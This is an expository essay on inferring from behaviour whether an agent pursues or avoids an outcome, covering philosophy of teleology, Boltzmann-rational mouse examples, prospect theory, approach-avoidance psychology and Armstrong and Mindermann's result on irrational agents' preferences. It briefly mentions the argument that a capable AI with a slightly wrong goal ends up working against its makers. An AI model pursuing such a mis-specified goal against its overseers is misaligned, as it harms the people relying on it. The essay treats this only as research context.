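# Distinguishing an agent that wants X and fails from an agent that wants to avoid X

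## The question and what is needed to state it

Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists all try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a mouse or a program. The inference is harder when some outcome X never occurs, because an agent that wants X and fails can look the same from the outside as an agent that wants to avoid X and succeeds.

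A patient goes home with a bottle of tablets and comes back a month later with the bottle still full. She may have meant to take them and forgotten every evening, or she may have decided on the first day that the side effects were not worth it. Her doctor, who sees only the full bottle, can't tell which. A reminder on her phone would help her if she forgot but annoy her if she had refused.

The question came up in its general form in November 2014, when a reading group on the forum LessWrong was working through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That week's subject was the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. One participant found the thesis obvious, apart from some technicalities: an agent with limited resources cannot follow certain goals. The example was the goal of computing at least 1,000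 digits of Chaitin's constant, a number (roughly, the chance that a randomly chosen program ever stops running) whose digits no general procedure delivers. Another participant replied that this raised a wider issue: when an agent never gets X, how can anyone tell whether it was trying for X and falling short, or trying to keep clear of it? The failure in the example is total, which is why it brings the issue out so well. An agent that spends its whole existence on the digits never reaches the thousandth, and neither does an agent that would do anything to keep the thousandth digit from coming to light. (A third participant answered that purpose is in principle easy to detect, and linked to a program meant to do it.)

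### Other reasons why X did not happen

Besides failure and avoidance, indifference could explain why an agent never gets X. It probably explains most of what any given agent never does. For example, a woman who has never visited Ulaanbaatar has probably tried neither to get there nor to stay away. But if X would often come about by luck, it should occasionally happen to an indifferent agent, so a long run without X starts to need another explanation.

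It is also possible that the agent has no goals, in which case "wants" is the wrong word. The standard illustration is the blue-minimizing robot, a thought experiment that *Reducing Agents*, a post on the same forum, takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. The robot has a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera across the scene and averages the colour values of the pixels. Where the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at that spot and moves on. Someone watching it would conclude that it wants less blue in the world. But if a lens that inverts colours is put over the camera, the robot does nothing to prevent this or correct for it. It keeps firing at whatever registers as blue, which now means yellow things, and doesn't fire at blue ones.

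*Reducing Agents* rejects explaining the robot's behavior by goals. On its account, the robot's code is enough to predict everything it will do, with or without the lens, and nothing in the code is a goal that the robot could fail at. Someone who does explain the behavior by goals could say that the robot with the lens still wants to get rid of blue but isn't intelligent enough to do it. An observer who arrived after someone had fitted the lens could just as easily say that the robot hates yellow and is succeeding.

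That is a fair verdict on this robot, but the argument behind it is easy to overextend. The same post applies it to a program that searches ahead for winning moves in Connect 4. If somebody blocks the top of the board for a few seconds, the program lets go of its piece and never notices that it has not moved. So, the post concludes, it never had the goal of winning. But any description simpler than the full mechanism will go wrong somewhere, and a description of a person is no exception. It seems better to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, namely how well one can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it optimises some goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* has a neat pair of cases for this. One program plays noughts and crosses by reading the rules and searching for the best move; another looks up the same moves in a giant table. They play identically until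 somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program adapts and goes on playing perfectly. The table goes on producing the old moves and loses to almost anyone. (A newcomer who saw only the reversed game might well take the table for a player that was trying to lose.)

Biologists have a version of this dispute about organisms. *Goal attributions in biology* considers whether a statement that ascribes a goal is literally true, an anthropomorphic bias, or a useful heuristic. Someone who takes the heuristic view can still ask whether failure or avoidance better describes a case, since one may predict the agent's next move when the other doesn't.

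### If an agent wants whatever it brings about

The question cannot be stated if we define an agent as wanting whatever it brings about, because "wants X and does not get X" becomes a contradiction. Under this definition, the patient wanted a full bottle, and the agent working on Chaitin's constant wanted to stop short of the thousandth digit. Both conclusions follow from the definition alone, without any evidence about what either wanted. Changing the definition to "an agent wants what it usually brings about" allows for occasional failures, but it still rules out an agent that fails more often than it succeeds, and the hard cases are all of that kind.

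A similar but weaker definition appears in discussions of AI. The post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a chess program that wins however its opponent moves behaves as though it had checkmate as an internal goal. It describes an AI's failures at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires as "two sides of the same coin". This may well be right as a claim about how competence and goal-directedness grow together. But it is not much use for a system that keeps failing, because "it wanted to succeed" has little meaning for such a system in this sense of the word.

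The problem is older than AI, and philosophers of science have examined it in some detail. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable concept by defining it from an object's behaviour alone, without reference to its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admitted that this was vague, and tightened it for behaviour they called teleological, which is controlled by negative feedback. In such behaviour, the object continually corrects its movement according to its remaining distance from the goal, as a torpedo does when it steers by signals from its target.

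They also described two failures. A machine built to hit a moving light overshoots, turns back too hard, and swings more and more widely until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, lifting a glass of water to his mouth, shakes more and more as the glass gets closer, and spills the water. In both cases Rosenblueth and colleagues say without hesitation what the purpose was. They know because an engineer designed the machine to hit the light and an examiner asked the patient to carry the glass. Someone who saw only the movements would know neither fact, and might think that the light was driving the machine away.

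Ten years later the philosopher Richard Braithwaite tried to characterise goal-directed behaviour more fully. According to Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, he identified two marks of it, plasticity and variancy. Plasticity means the agent has several ways to the goal and tries another when one is blocked, as a rat does in a maze. Variancy means the agent can reach the goal from many different starting points and under different conditions. Both help to separate a torpedo from a falling stone. Both also rest on a record of goals reached, and Israel Scheffler attacked them on this point in 1963.

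*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) reconstructs Scheffler's objection to behaviourist accounts of goals. If observers may ascribe a goal only after they have seen agents of that kind reach it by various routes, they have no basis for ascribing a goal that such agents rarely or never reach. But if the behaviourist drops the demand for success, too many goals fit the behaviour. When a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching is equally consistent with its being after a mouse or a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat example does not mention avoidance, but avoidance is also a candidate, since the cat might be trying to stop mice from coming out.

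Tugby doubts that a behaviourist can identify the cat's goal from what it would do, while allowing that this is the behaviourist's best chance. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it and kept chasing when it ran. But if the owner had put down a plate of salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would have forgotten the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it did not sit down at the hole for cream, so pursuing something does not prove that the cat came for it. The case most relevant to the present question is one that Tugby takes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey strikes to kill but systematically misses, so that it generally only wounds. Everything the bird does and would do fits a goal of wounding. Because its misses are systematic, they are not exceptions to a pattern,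 as occasional errors would be, and nothing in the behaviour marks them as errors.

Another approach is to include ability in the definition. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, says that an animal has a goal if it reliably does whatever would bring the goal about, provided that the act is within its physical competence. A dog that can't reach the meat on the high shelf can then still want it. The proviso accounts for failures caused by obstacles or injuries, but not for the patient who forgets her tablets, since she is physically able to swallow them. It also requires the observer to know what the animal can do before finding out what it wants.

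An everyday explanation of an action by its goal can be correct even if the action fails. Salmon explains his trip to an Italian grocery by his desire for fresh pasta and his belief that the shop sold it, and notes that the explanation would be just as correct if the shop had sold out. Most people surely think about failure this way. But this explanation places the goal in the agent's state before the act, and an observer of a mouse or a trained program needs some way to find out what that state is. The philosophical debate is also still open. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that organisms are goal-directed both common sense and philosophically problematic.

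### Goals, competence and behaviour as separate terms

Computer scientists have a vocabulary that keeps the goal and the competence apart, and most later attempts at the problem use it. A policy is the rule that says what an agent does in each situation, or how likely each action is. A reward function, or utility function, is a numerical statement of what the agent wants, with higher numbers for what it prefers. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into a policy. It may be excellent or full of flaws; forgetfulness belongs in the planner, and so does the bird's bad aim. In symbols,

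policy = planner(reward function).

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function. The observer sees samples of the policy and has to explain them with a reward function and a planner, neither of which is observed. "Wants X and fails" combines a reward for X with a poor planner, while "wants to avoid X" combines a penalty for X with a good one.

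To make the inference possible, researchers usually assume a particular planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational one, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′)),

where U(a) is the value of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 value has no influence and the choice is random. As β grows the agent picks the best action more and more reliably, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the cheap ones, because an action's probability falls off exponentially with the value it gives up. A negative β describes an agent that chooses the worse option more often than the better one.

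### The mouse and the cheese

A small example is enough to put numbers on this. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it can tell which end. It makes one move, left or right. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The cheese has to change sides between runs, because if it were always on the left, we couldn't tell a mouse that follows the cheese from one that always turns left.

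Suppose the mouse is Boltzmann-rational with β = log 2 (the natural logarithm, about 0.69). The move towards the cheese then has weight exp(log 2) = 2, and the move away has weight exp(−log 2) = 1/2. The mouse therefore moves towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. It wants the cheese but misses it one time in five. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with a chance level of 0 for a mouse that moves at random.

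Other mice come from changing the utilities or β:

| The mouse | Utility with cheese / without | β | Probability of moving towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants the cheese, fairly competent | +1 / −1 | log 2 | 0.8 |
| wants to avoid the cheese, equally competent | −1 / +1 | log 2 | 0.2 |
| does not care | 0 / 0 | any | 0.5 |
| wants the cheese, chooses at random | +1 / −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| wants the cheese, tends to choose the worse move | +1 / −1 | −log 2 | 0.2 |

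A clockwork mouse with a smell sensor and no goals could produce any of these numbers, if somebody built it to.

Suppose first that the observer knows that β is log 2. A single wrong turn is then weak evidence, because the cheese-seeking mouse makes one in every five runs. Ten wrong turns in a row are strong evidence of avoidance, because the seeker would produce them about once in ten million tries and the avoider about once in nine. With the planner fixed, the two mice are therefore easy to tell apart, and more data make it easier. But the observer is not told β. If β can take any value, the avoider and the seeker that tends to choose the worse move both turn toward the cheese with probability 0.2, so no number of runs can distinguish them. This is the simplest instance of a general impossibility result.

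The two mice at 0.2 need opposite kinds of help. If a helper brings the cheese to the seeker that keeps choosing badly, the seeker's average utility rises from −0.6 to +1. Bringing it to the avoider lowers the avoider's average utility from +0.6 to −1. A helper that misjudges how much the seeker wants the cheese still does some good by bringing it, but a helper that gets the sign wrong does more harm the better it is at delivering cheese.

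People who worry about advanced AI make a similar argument that a very intelligent system with even a slightly wrong goal ends up working against its makers. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* accepts that argument if the system has goals. The mouse's helper can do its damage without great intelligence because its error about the goal is as large as such an error can be.

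## Pursuing an outcome and avoiding its opposite

The mouse that wants the cheese has a utility of +1 with it and −1 without it. These utilities are the same whether the cheese attracts the mouse or the mouse can't bear to go without it. In ordinary speech, those are different motives (pursuing X and avoiding not-X), and wanting to keep away from the cheese (avoiding X) is a third. Despite their similar names, avoiding not-X leads the mouse toward the cheese and avoiding X leads it away.

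### Two outcomes

Suppose we represent a mouse's attraction to the cheese with a utility of 2 for getting it and 0 for going without, and another mouse's dread of going without with a utility of 0 for getting it and −2 for going without. With β = log 2, the attracted mouse's two moves have weights of 4 and 1, and the dreading mouse's have weights of 1 and 1/4. Both mice move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, as the mouse with utilities of +1 and −1 did.

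They match because their utilities differ only by a constant. Adding c to every utility multiplies every weight by exp(βc), and that factor cancels:

exp(β · (U(a) + c)) / Σ exp(β · (U(a′) + c)) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′)).

With only two outcomes, then, pursuing X and avoiding not-X are the same preference. No record of choices, however long, can distinguish them, and a helper doesn't need to, since bringing the cheese is right in both cases. The mouse that avoids the cheese has utilities of −2 with it and 0 without it, and moves towards it with probability 0.2. Turning this mouse into either of the others would require multiplying its utilities by −1, not just adding a constant.

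Arbital's *Utility function* illustrates the general point with ice cream. If no ice cream is worth 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8, we can add 5 to all three numbers or double them, and the agent will act as before, because only the relative sizes of the intervals matter. This is true for an agent that always takes the best option. For a noisy mouse, adding a constant still changes nothing, but doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling β. If the utilities were 1 and 0, so that the gap was 1 instead of 2, the mouse would reach the cheese only two times in three.

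### A neutral outcome

Suppose the mouse can now meet cheese (X), nothing (N) or a cat (Y). A mouse that only pursues cheese assigns these utilities of 1, 0 and 0. A mouse that only avoids cats assigns them 0, 0 and −1. One tunnel is empty, and the other is equally likely to hold the cheese or the cat. Expected utility theory, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma sets it out, requires an agent to weight each outcome's utility by its probability and choose the act with the highest sum. The empty tunnel is worth 0 to both mice. The other tunnel is worth 0.5 to the cheese-pursuer, which enters it, and −0.5 to the cat-avoider, which chooses the empty one.

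| The mouse | Utility of cheese / nothing / cat | Cheese or nothing? | Nothing or cat? | Nothing or the gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pursues the cheese | 1 / 0 / 0 | cheese | either | gamble |
| avoids the cat | 0 / 0 / −1 | either | nothing | nothing |
| avoids the cheese | −1 / 0 / 0 | nothing | either | nothing |

A mouse avoiding the cat and a mouse avoiding the cheese would both refuse the gamble, so you cannot tell from a refusal which one the mouse is avoiding. Offering a choice between cheese alone and nothing distinguishes the two.

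"Not-X" has also become ambiguous. If it means everything other than X, an agent that avoids not-X has utilities of 0, −1 and −1, which are the cheese-pursuer's utilities minus 1. Pursuing X and avoiding not-X are then equivalent, however many outcomes there are. But pursuing X is no longer equivalent to avoiding its opposite. The two were indistinguishable in the corridor because going without the cheese was both the opposite of getting it and the only alternative.

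Most real agents do some of both. If the cheese is worth a and the cat −b, with nothing at 0, the mouse should accept a chance p of cheese whenever p·a exceeds (1 − p)·b, that is, when

p > b / (a + b).

An experimenter could measure how much the cat matters to the mouse relative to the cheese by raising p until the mouse goes in. The pure pursuer goes in at any p above zero, while the pure avoider goes in only when p reaches 1. This assumes that the mouse knows the odds and chooses well. With β = log 2, the pursuer takes the even gamble only 59% of the time and the avoider 41%, so the experimenter would need nearly a hundred runs to be confident which mouse was in the tunnels.

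Offering an agent gambles can reveal preferences that its ranking of the outcomes doesn't. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with even chances of a win or a loss of 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. The ranking is the same in both cases (win, then safe, then loss), so an observer who knows the full ranking still can't tell which action the agent would choose.

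### When the agent decides how long a run lasts

Adding a constant to the reward at each step does change behaviour when the agent controls how long a run lasts. Suppose a door is three steps from the mouse, and the run ends when the mouse goes through it or after 20 steps, whichever comes first. At −1 per step, leaving directly gives a total reward of −3 and staying gives −20, so the mouse leaves. At +1 per step, the totals are 3 and 20, so it stays. The two reward functions differ only by a constant of 2 per step, but this adds up to 2n over a run of n steps, so longer runs gain more from it.

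If we lock the door, every run lasts 20 steps. Suppose we also put cheese at one end of the corridor that adds 5 to the total. The mouse on +1 per step now totals 25 with the cheese and 20 without it, and the mouse on −1 totals −15 with it and −20 without it, so both go for the cheese. Knox and colleagues describe a small grid world where the sign does matter. Each step on the way to a goal gives −1, and changing that to +1 makes staying away from the goal the best policy.

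The constant matters here because it changes the rewards before the end of the run but leaves the reward after it at 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for idealised agents that maximise expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, and show that such an agent values it exactly like an endless reward of 0. If its other rewards are never negative, and something better than 0 is available, an agent that knows its environment will not take an action that leads to certain death. If they are all negative, it will take such an action as soon as one is available. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

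Real learning programs show the same effect. GAIL, an imitation learning method, trains a program to do a task from demonstrations by rewarding behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared versions of this reward. In every environment, agents given only positive rewards failed to learn the task and ran until the time limit. Agents given negative rewards did well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment where episodes could end in other ways too, these agents ended them sooner but completed the task less often.

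When there was only one way out, the negatively rewarded agents appeared to want to finish the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that can expose this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping will do well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

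The constant also causes a problem when researchers infer rewards from comparisons. They often show a person two stretches of behaviour of equal length, ask which is better, and assume that the answer depends on the total reward in each. A constant then adds the same amount to both totals, so the answers can't show whether each step is worth +1 or −1, and hence whether the agent should head for the goal or keep away. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one repair, which is to treat a finished run as continuing forever at reward 0, so that the learner has a fixed point to measure from. Knox and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people judge a stretch by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Because the constant changes which behaviour is best, it then affects the answers.

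### Gains, losses and the reference point

Humans seem to bring a neutral point of their own to a choice. In prospect theory, the account of choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they have now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the value of an amount x as

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses.

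In prospect theory, an exponent α below 1 makes the second hundred dollars matter less than the first, and a loss multiplier λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains, which is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students.

An even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 gains $50 on average. But v(200) is about 106 and v(−100) about −129, so the gamble has a negative value, and someone with these parameters turns it down. (This leaves out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, which would make the gamble look slightly worse.) The formula implies that the prize would have to be about $250 for them to accept. When the students named the prize they would need to risk losing $100, their median answer was $202, so the fitted curve somewhat overstates their caution.

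Adding a constant to every payoff also changed the same students' choices. They compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger prize. They needed a prize of $112 to find the two equally attractive, which is $62 more in return for risking $30 more. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted only $29 more to accept a worse outcome that was still $30 lower. The added $70 should make almost no difference to someone who cares only about total wealth.

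In the tunnels, λ corresponds to b/a. A person with λ = 2.25 and equal stakes should accept a gamble only with at least a 69% chance of winning, so they can refuse an even gamble and still want the prize.

Loss aversion has held up fairly well as an average. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) found a mean λ of 1.955 from 607 estimates in 150 articles. Two earlier meta-analyses, cited in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), reported lower values. One gave 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries, and the other gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of brand choice.

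Loss aversion appears to be less common than earlier studies suggested. Those studies, mostly of students, found 70–90% of participants loss averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed three representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, and found that about half would accept gambles that include a possible loss and lose money on average. Many people gave gains more weight than losses, and these people were also more likely to report recent gambling. An observer who assumes a λ of 2 for a stranger therefore has a good chance of misreading them.

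### Approach and avoidance in psychology

Psychologists use "approach" and "avoidance" for motives as well as movements. In Neal Miller's classic theory, an agent can have both towards the same thing, as people do with a campfire, which can warm them or burn them. Both tendencies grow as the agent comes nearer, but avoidance usually grows faster. Suppose some cheese lies next to a sleeping cat, and that at a distance of d metres a mouse's tendency to approach has strength 6 − d/2 and its tendency to avoid has strength 9 − 2d. At 4 metres, approach is stronger (4 against 1), so the mouse comes closer. At 1 metre, avoidance is stronger (7 against 5.5), so it backs off. At 2 metres both are 5, and the mouse hovers there.

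This mouse wants the cheese but also avoids it, so neither "failed" nor "avoided" fully explains why it never gets the cheese. Avoidance tends to have the steeper slope, but it does not always. If approach were steeper, the mouse would run away from the cheese from anywhere beyond the crossing point and run to it from anywhere inside. The gradients are still in use. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* takes them as the starting point for a model of how people move in relation to other players in a computer task.

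Charles Carver and Michael Scheier described the two motives as feedback loops. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* explains the discrepancy-reducing loop, in which the agent compares what it perceives with a reference value and acts on its surroundings to shrink the difference. In a discrepancy-enlarging loop, the agent acts to increase the difference. The reference value may be a kind of person one is afraid of becoming, as in *Customizing Your Demons*.

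If each correction removes half the distance, a mouse that starts 4 metres from the cheese is next at 2 metres, then 1, then 0.5. If the mouse is fleeing and each correction adds half the distance, it goes from 4 metres to 6, 9 and 13.5. But a mouse that seeks the cheese and overcorrects can produce the same distances as the fleeing mouse. If it moves two and a half times the distance towards the cheese at every step, it overshoots from 4 metres on one side to 6 on the other, then to 9 and 13.5, much like the machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, which swings ever more widely around its light. Someone who recorded only the distances could not tell the two mice apart, but someone who also recorded the side would see the overcorrecting mouse pass the cheese at every step.

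The reducing loop is standard in engineering, and psychologists continue to build on it. The enlarging loop has received less attention, and it can hardly explain avoidance by itself because nothing in it stops the agent. In practice, the agent is stopped by a wall, tiredness, or a goal it is trying to reach. For example, a teenager who wants above all not to be like her parents has to be like somebody, and may end up copying her friends.

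Andrew Elliot, who studies achievement, distinguishes pursuit from avoidance by whether a desirable or an undesirable possibility directs the behaviour. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* gives the example of two students who are both working for an A. One looks forward to the A as an accomplishment, while the other sees any lower grade as a failure. If both students distinguish only between an A and anything less, then by the argument from constants they have the same preference, and we can't tell them apart by their choices between grades.

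The difference may still show in how they feel. In *Motivated with joy or anxiety*, 20 participants did a task under both framings. Afterwards, they rated their enjoyment at 5.80 on average for approach and 2.65 for avoidance, and their anxiety at 3.33 for approach and 4.88 for avoidance. The differences are large, but the sample is small. The ratings also show only that framing affects feelings, not that anyone could infer the framing from behaviour.

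But behaviour depends on more than the outcomes. *Manipulating the contribution of approach-avoidance to the perturbation of economic choice* describes an experiment in which people sometimes had to press a button to accept a risky option and sometimes accepted it by doing nothing. Having to press made them less likely to accept options that involved losses, but made no difference for gains. So the way an experimenter asks for a choice can make someone look more averse to an outcome than they otherwise would.

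### What each looks like from outside

An approach goal with a single target is satisfied by only one state, while an avoidance goal is satisfied by any state except the one being avoided. In a room of 100 squares, a mouse with a utility of 1 on one square and 0 elsewhere should end up on that square wherever it starts. A mouse with a utility of −1 on one square and 0 elsewhere does equally well on any of the other 99, so its runs should end all over the room.

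This makes approach much easier to detect. A mouse that stops at random lands on a given square once in a hundred runs, so even two or three runs that end there are strong evidence that its stops aren't random. But a mouse that stops at random also has about a 90% chance of missing that square in all of ten runs. Missing it every time is therefore almost no evidence of avoidance, unless something keeps pushing the mouse towards the square or chance would often put it there. Infants may well also find approach easier to recognize.

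An agent's movements can make pursuit look like avoidance, or avoidance look like pursuit. Someone who wants to see a new town every summer has an approach goal, but never ends up in the same place twice. A mouse that hovers 2 metres from the cheese returns to that distance whenever it strays, though it has no liking for the distance itself. If a mouse's utility keeps rising with its distance from a cat in one corner of a room, the mouse will settle in the opposite corner, the single best square, as if it wanted to be there. *Protean Kinematics* mentions single-celled organisms that move towards weak light and away from strong light, so an observer who tried only one brightness would see only one of the two behaviours.

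Fleeing to a single refuge is the hardest of these cases. If the room has one hole and the cat can reach every other square, a frightened mouse runs to the hole from wherever it is and goes straight back if someone drags it out. A mouse that loved the hole would do the same. The frightened mouse's utility is 0 in the hole and −1 everywhere else, while the hole-lover's is 1 and 0. These utilities differ only by a constant, so the two mice have the same preference while the cat is there. Once the cat has gone, the hole-lover still heads for the hole, but the frightened mouse may stop anywhere.

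## Why behaviour does not fix the sign of a goal

Only an observer who knows the mouse's β can tell a mouse that avoids cheese from one that wants it and tends to choose the worse move. In machine learning, the natural plan is to have a program learn both what the mouse wants and how well it chooses from its behaviour. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argues that this can't work without further assumptions, even with a better model than the Boltzmann formula and enough behaviour from many different places. The title is only a slight exaggeration. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out the argument in full.

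### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. Their observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's entire policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Watching for longer would teach this observer nothing. The remaining task is to find a planner p and a reward function R such that

p(R) = π.

They call any such pair compatible with the policy.

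A planner in this sense is a function from reward functions to policies, such as the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β. It specifies how the mouse would act if it wanted the cheese, wanted to avoid it, or cared only about standing still. But the mouse has only one reward function, so the observer sees the planner's output for a single input and doesn't know what that input was.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever its input. The second half of the theorem applies when the observer is sure of the planner. If π is among the outputs of p, then by definition some reward function R gives p(R) = π.

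Consider the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.2. Someone could claim that it loves cheese, or that it longs to meet a cat, and its behaviour would contradict neither claim. Its planner might be one that moves towards the cheese a fifth of the time regardless of what the mouse wants. (The paper's policies have no randomness in them, but nothing in the proof depends on that.)

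This result is trivial. A planner that ignores the reward function is barely a planner, and we could rule it out by requiring planners to respond to the reward function. The negated pair is harder to rule out.

### The negated pair

For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R).

So −p takes a reward function, reverses its sign, and does what p would do with the result. If p is good at getting what a reward function favours, −p is equally good at getting what it disfavours. Now give −p the reversed reward function:

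−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same policy. The proof holds for any planner p, whether it is perfect, forgetful, or has many biases.

For a Boltzmann-rational mouse, reversing the planner means changing the sign of β, because exp(β · (−U)) = exp((−β) · U). A mouse that wants the cheese and has β = −log 2 therefore behaves the same as one that wants to avoid it and has β = log 2. For both, the move towards the cheese has weight 1/2 and the move away has weight 2, so they approach it with probability 0.2.

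Adding outcomes doesn't fix the sign of the goal. The cheese-pursuer in the tunnels took the even gamble between cheese and cat 59% of the time. A mouse with a utility of −1 for cheese and 0 for either nothing or a cat would take it just as often if its β were −log 2. The experimenter could use the gambles to distinguish the cheese-pursuer from the cat-avoider only because the experimenter already knew that β was positive.

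One might object that no real agent has a reversed planner, since a mouse that reliably finds the worse move must in some sense know which move is better. But an ordinary defect can do it. Suppose a mouse's nose is wired crosswise, so that cheese on the left smells as if it were on the right. This mouse wants the cheese and goes after it as competently as any other, and it moves away from the cheese 80% of the time. If we count the wiring as part of the planner, its planner is −p. (A chess program likewise plays the same moves if somebody reverses the sign of every score and has it look for the lowest.)

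In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a difference in belief also makes the same action consistent with opposite goals. Alice holds two kings, and the table shows a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and calling is sensible in both cases given what she believes.

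The paper acknowledges that we could learn more about a human Alice by watching her play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. It adds that we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

### Ambiguities that more watching can remove

Researchers knew from the start that inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, found that even if the agent is assumed to behave optimally, a large set of reward functions would make its observed policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this degeneracy. The set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives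 by as much as possible.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ambiguities into two kinds. One kind, representational unidentifiability, covers differences that never affect what an optimal agent does. An example is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which they regard as a choice of units, like counting in dollars or cents. Another is adding a constant to every reward, since their runs never end and the problem of the mouse that can leave by a door doesn't arise. They treat the all-zero reward function as a special case that no amount of watching can exclude.

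Experimental unidentifiability arises when an agent's surroundings don't give it choices that would reveal its preferences. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one arrangement, the agent gives up on x and settles for y, which shows that y is worth something to it and roughly how much. One maze is rarely enough. Amin and Singh simulated agents on 10 × 10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's value still averaged more than 5.

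Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough if the experimenter can completely control what each action does. The experimenter first finds the best state by a knockout, in which the agent repeatedly chooses which of two states to stay in until one state remains. A similar knockout finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes. The number of experiments needed to place all d states within ε of their true values, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows only with log(d/ε).

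Suppose a mouse values cheese at 3, getting nothing at 0 and meeting a cat at −1. On a scale from 0 to 1, these values become 1, 0.25 and 0, and the procedure will find them if the mouse always makes the best choice. A mouse with the same tastes that always makes the worst choice will pick the cat over everything else, so the experimenter will record the cat as the best state and cheese as the worst. This mouse is indifferent between getting nothing and a gamble with a 0.25 chance of cheese and a 0.75 chance of the cat, so the experimenter will put getting nothing at 0.75. The resulting scale has cheese at 0, getting nothing at 0.75 and the cat at 1, which is the reverse of the mouse's real scale. All of the mouse's choices are consistent with this result, and further experiments would only make it more precise.

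The procedure fails here because it assumes the agent is optimal. No change of action would improve an optimal policy. If a policy is optimal for both R and −R, no change of action would make it better or worse, so all the options in that environment are equally good. Except in that trivial case, assuming optimality rules out the wrong sign, so neither Ng and Russell nor Amin and Singh had to deal with that problem.

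Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be irrational and may remain even after observing it in many tasks. For example, suppose the planner p takes both the reward R and the environment E as inputs, and define −p(R, E) as p(−R, E). Then −p(−R, E) = p(R, E) in every environment, so changing the environment cannot distinguish (p, R) from the negated pair (−p, −R).

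### What the wrong sign can cost

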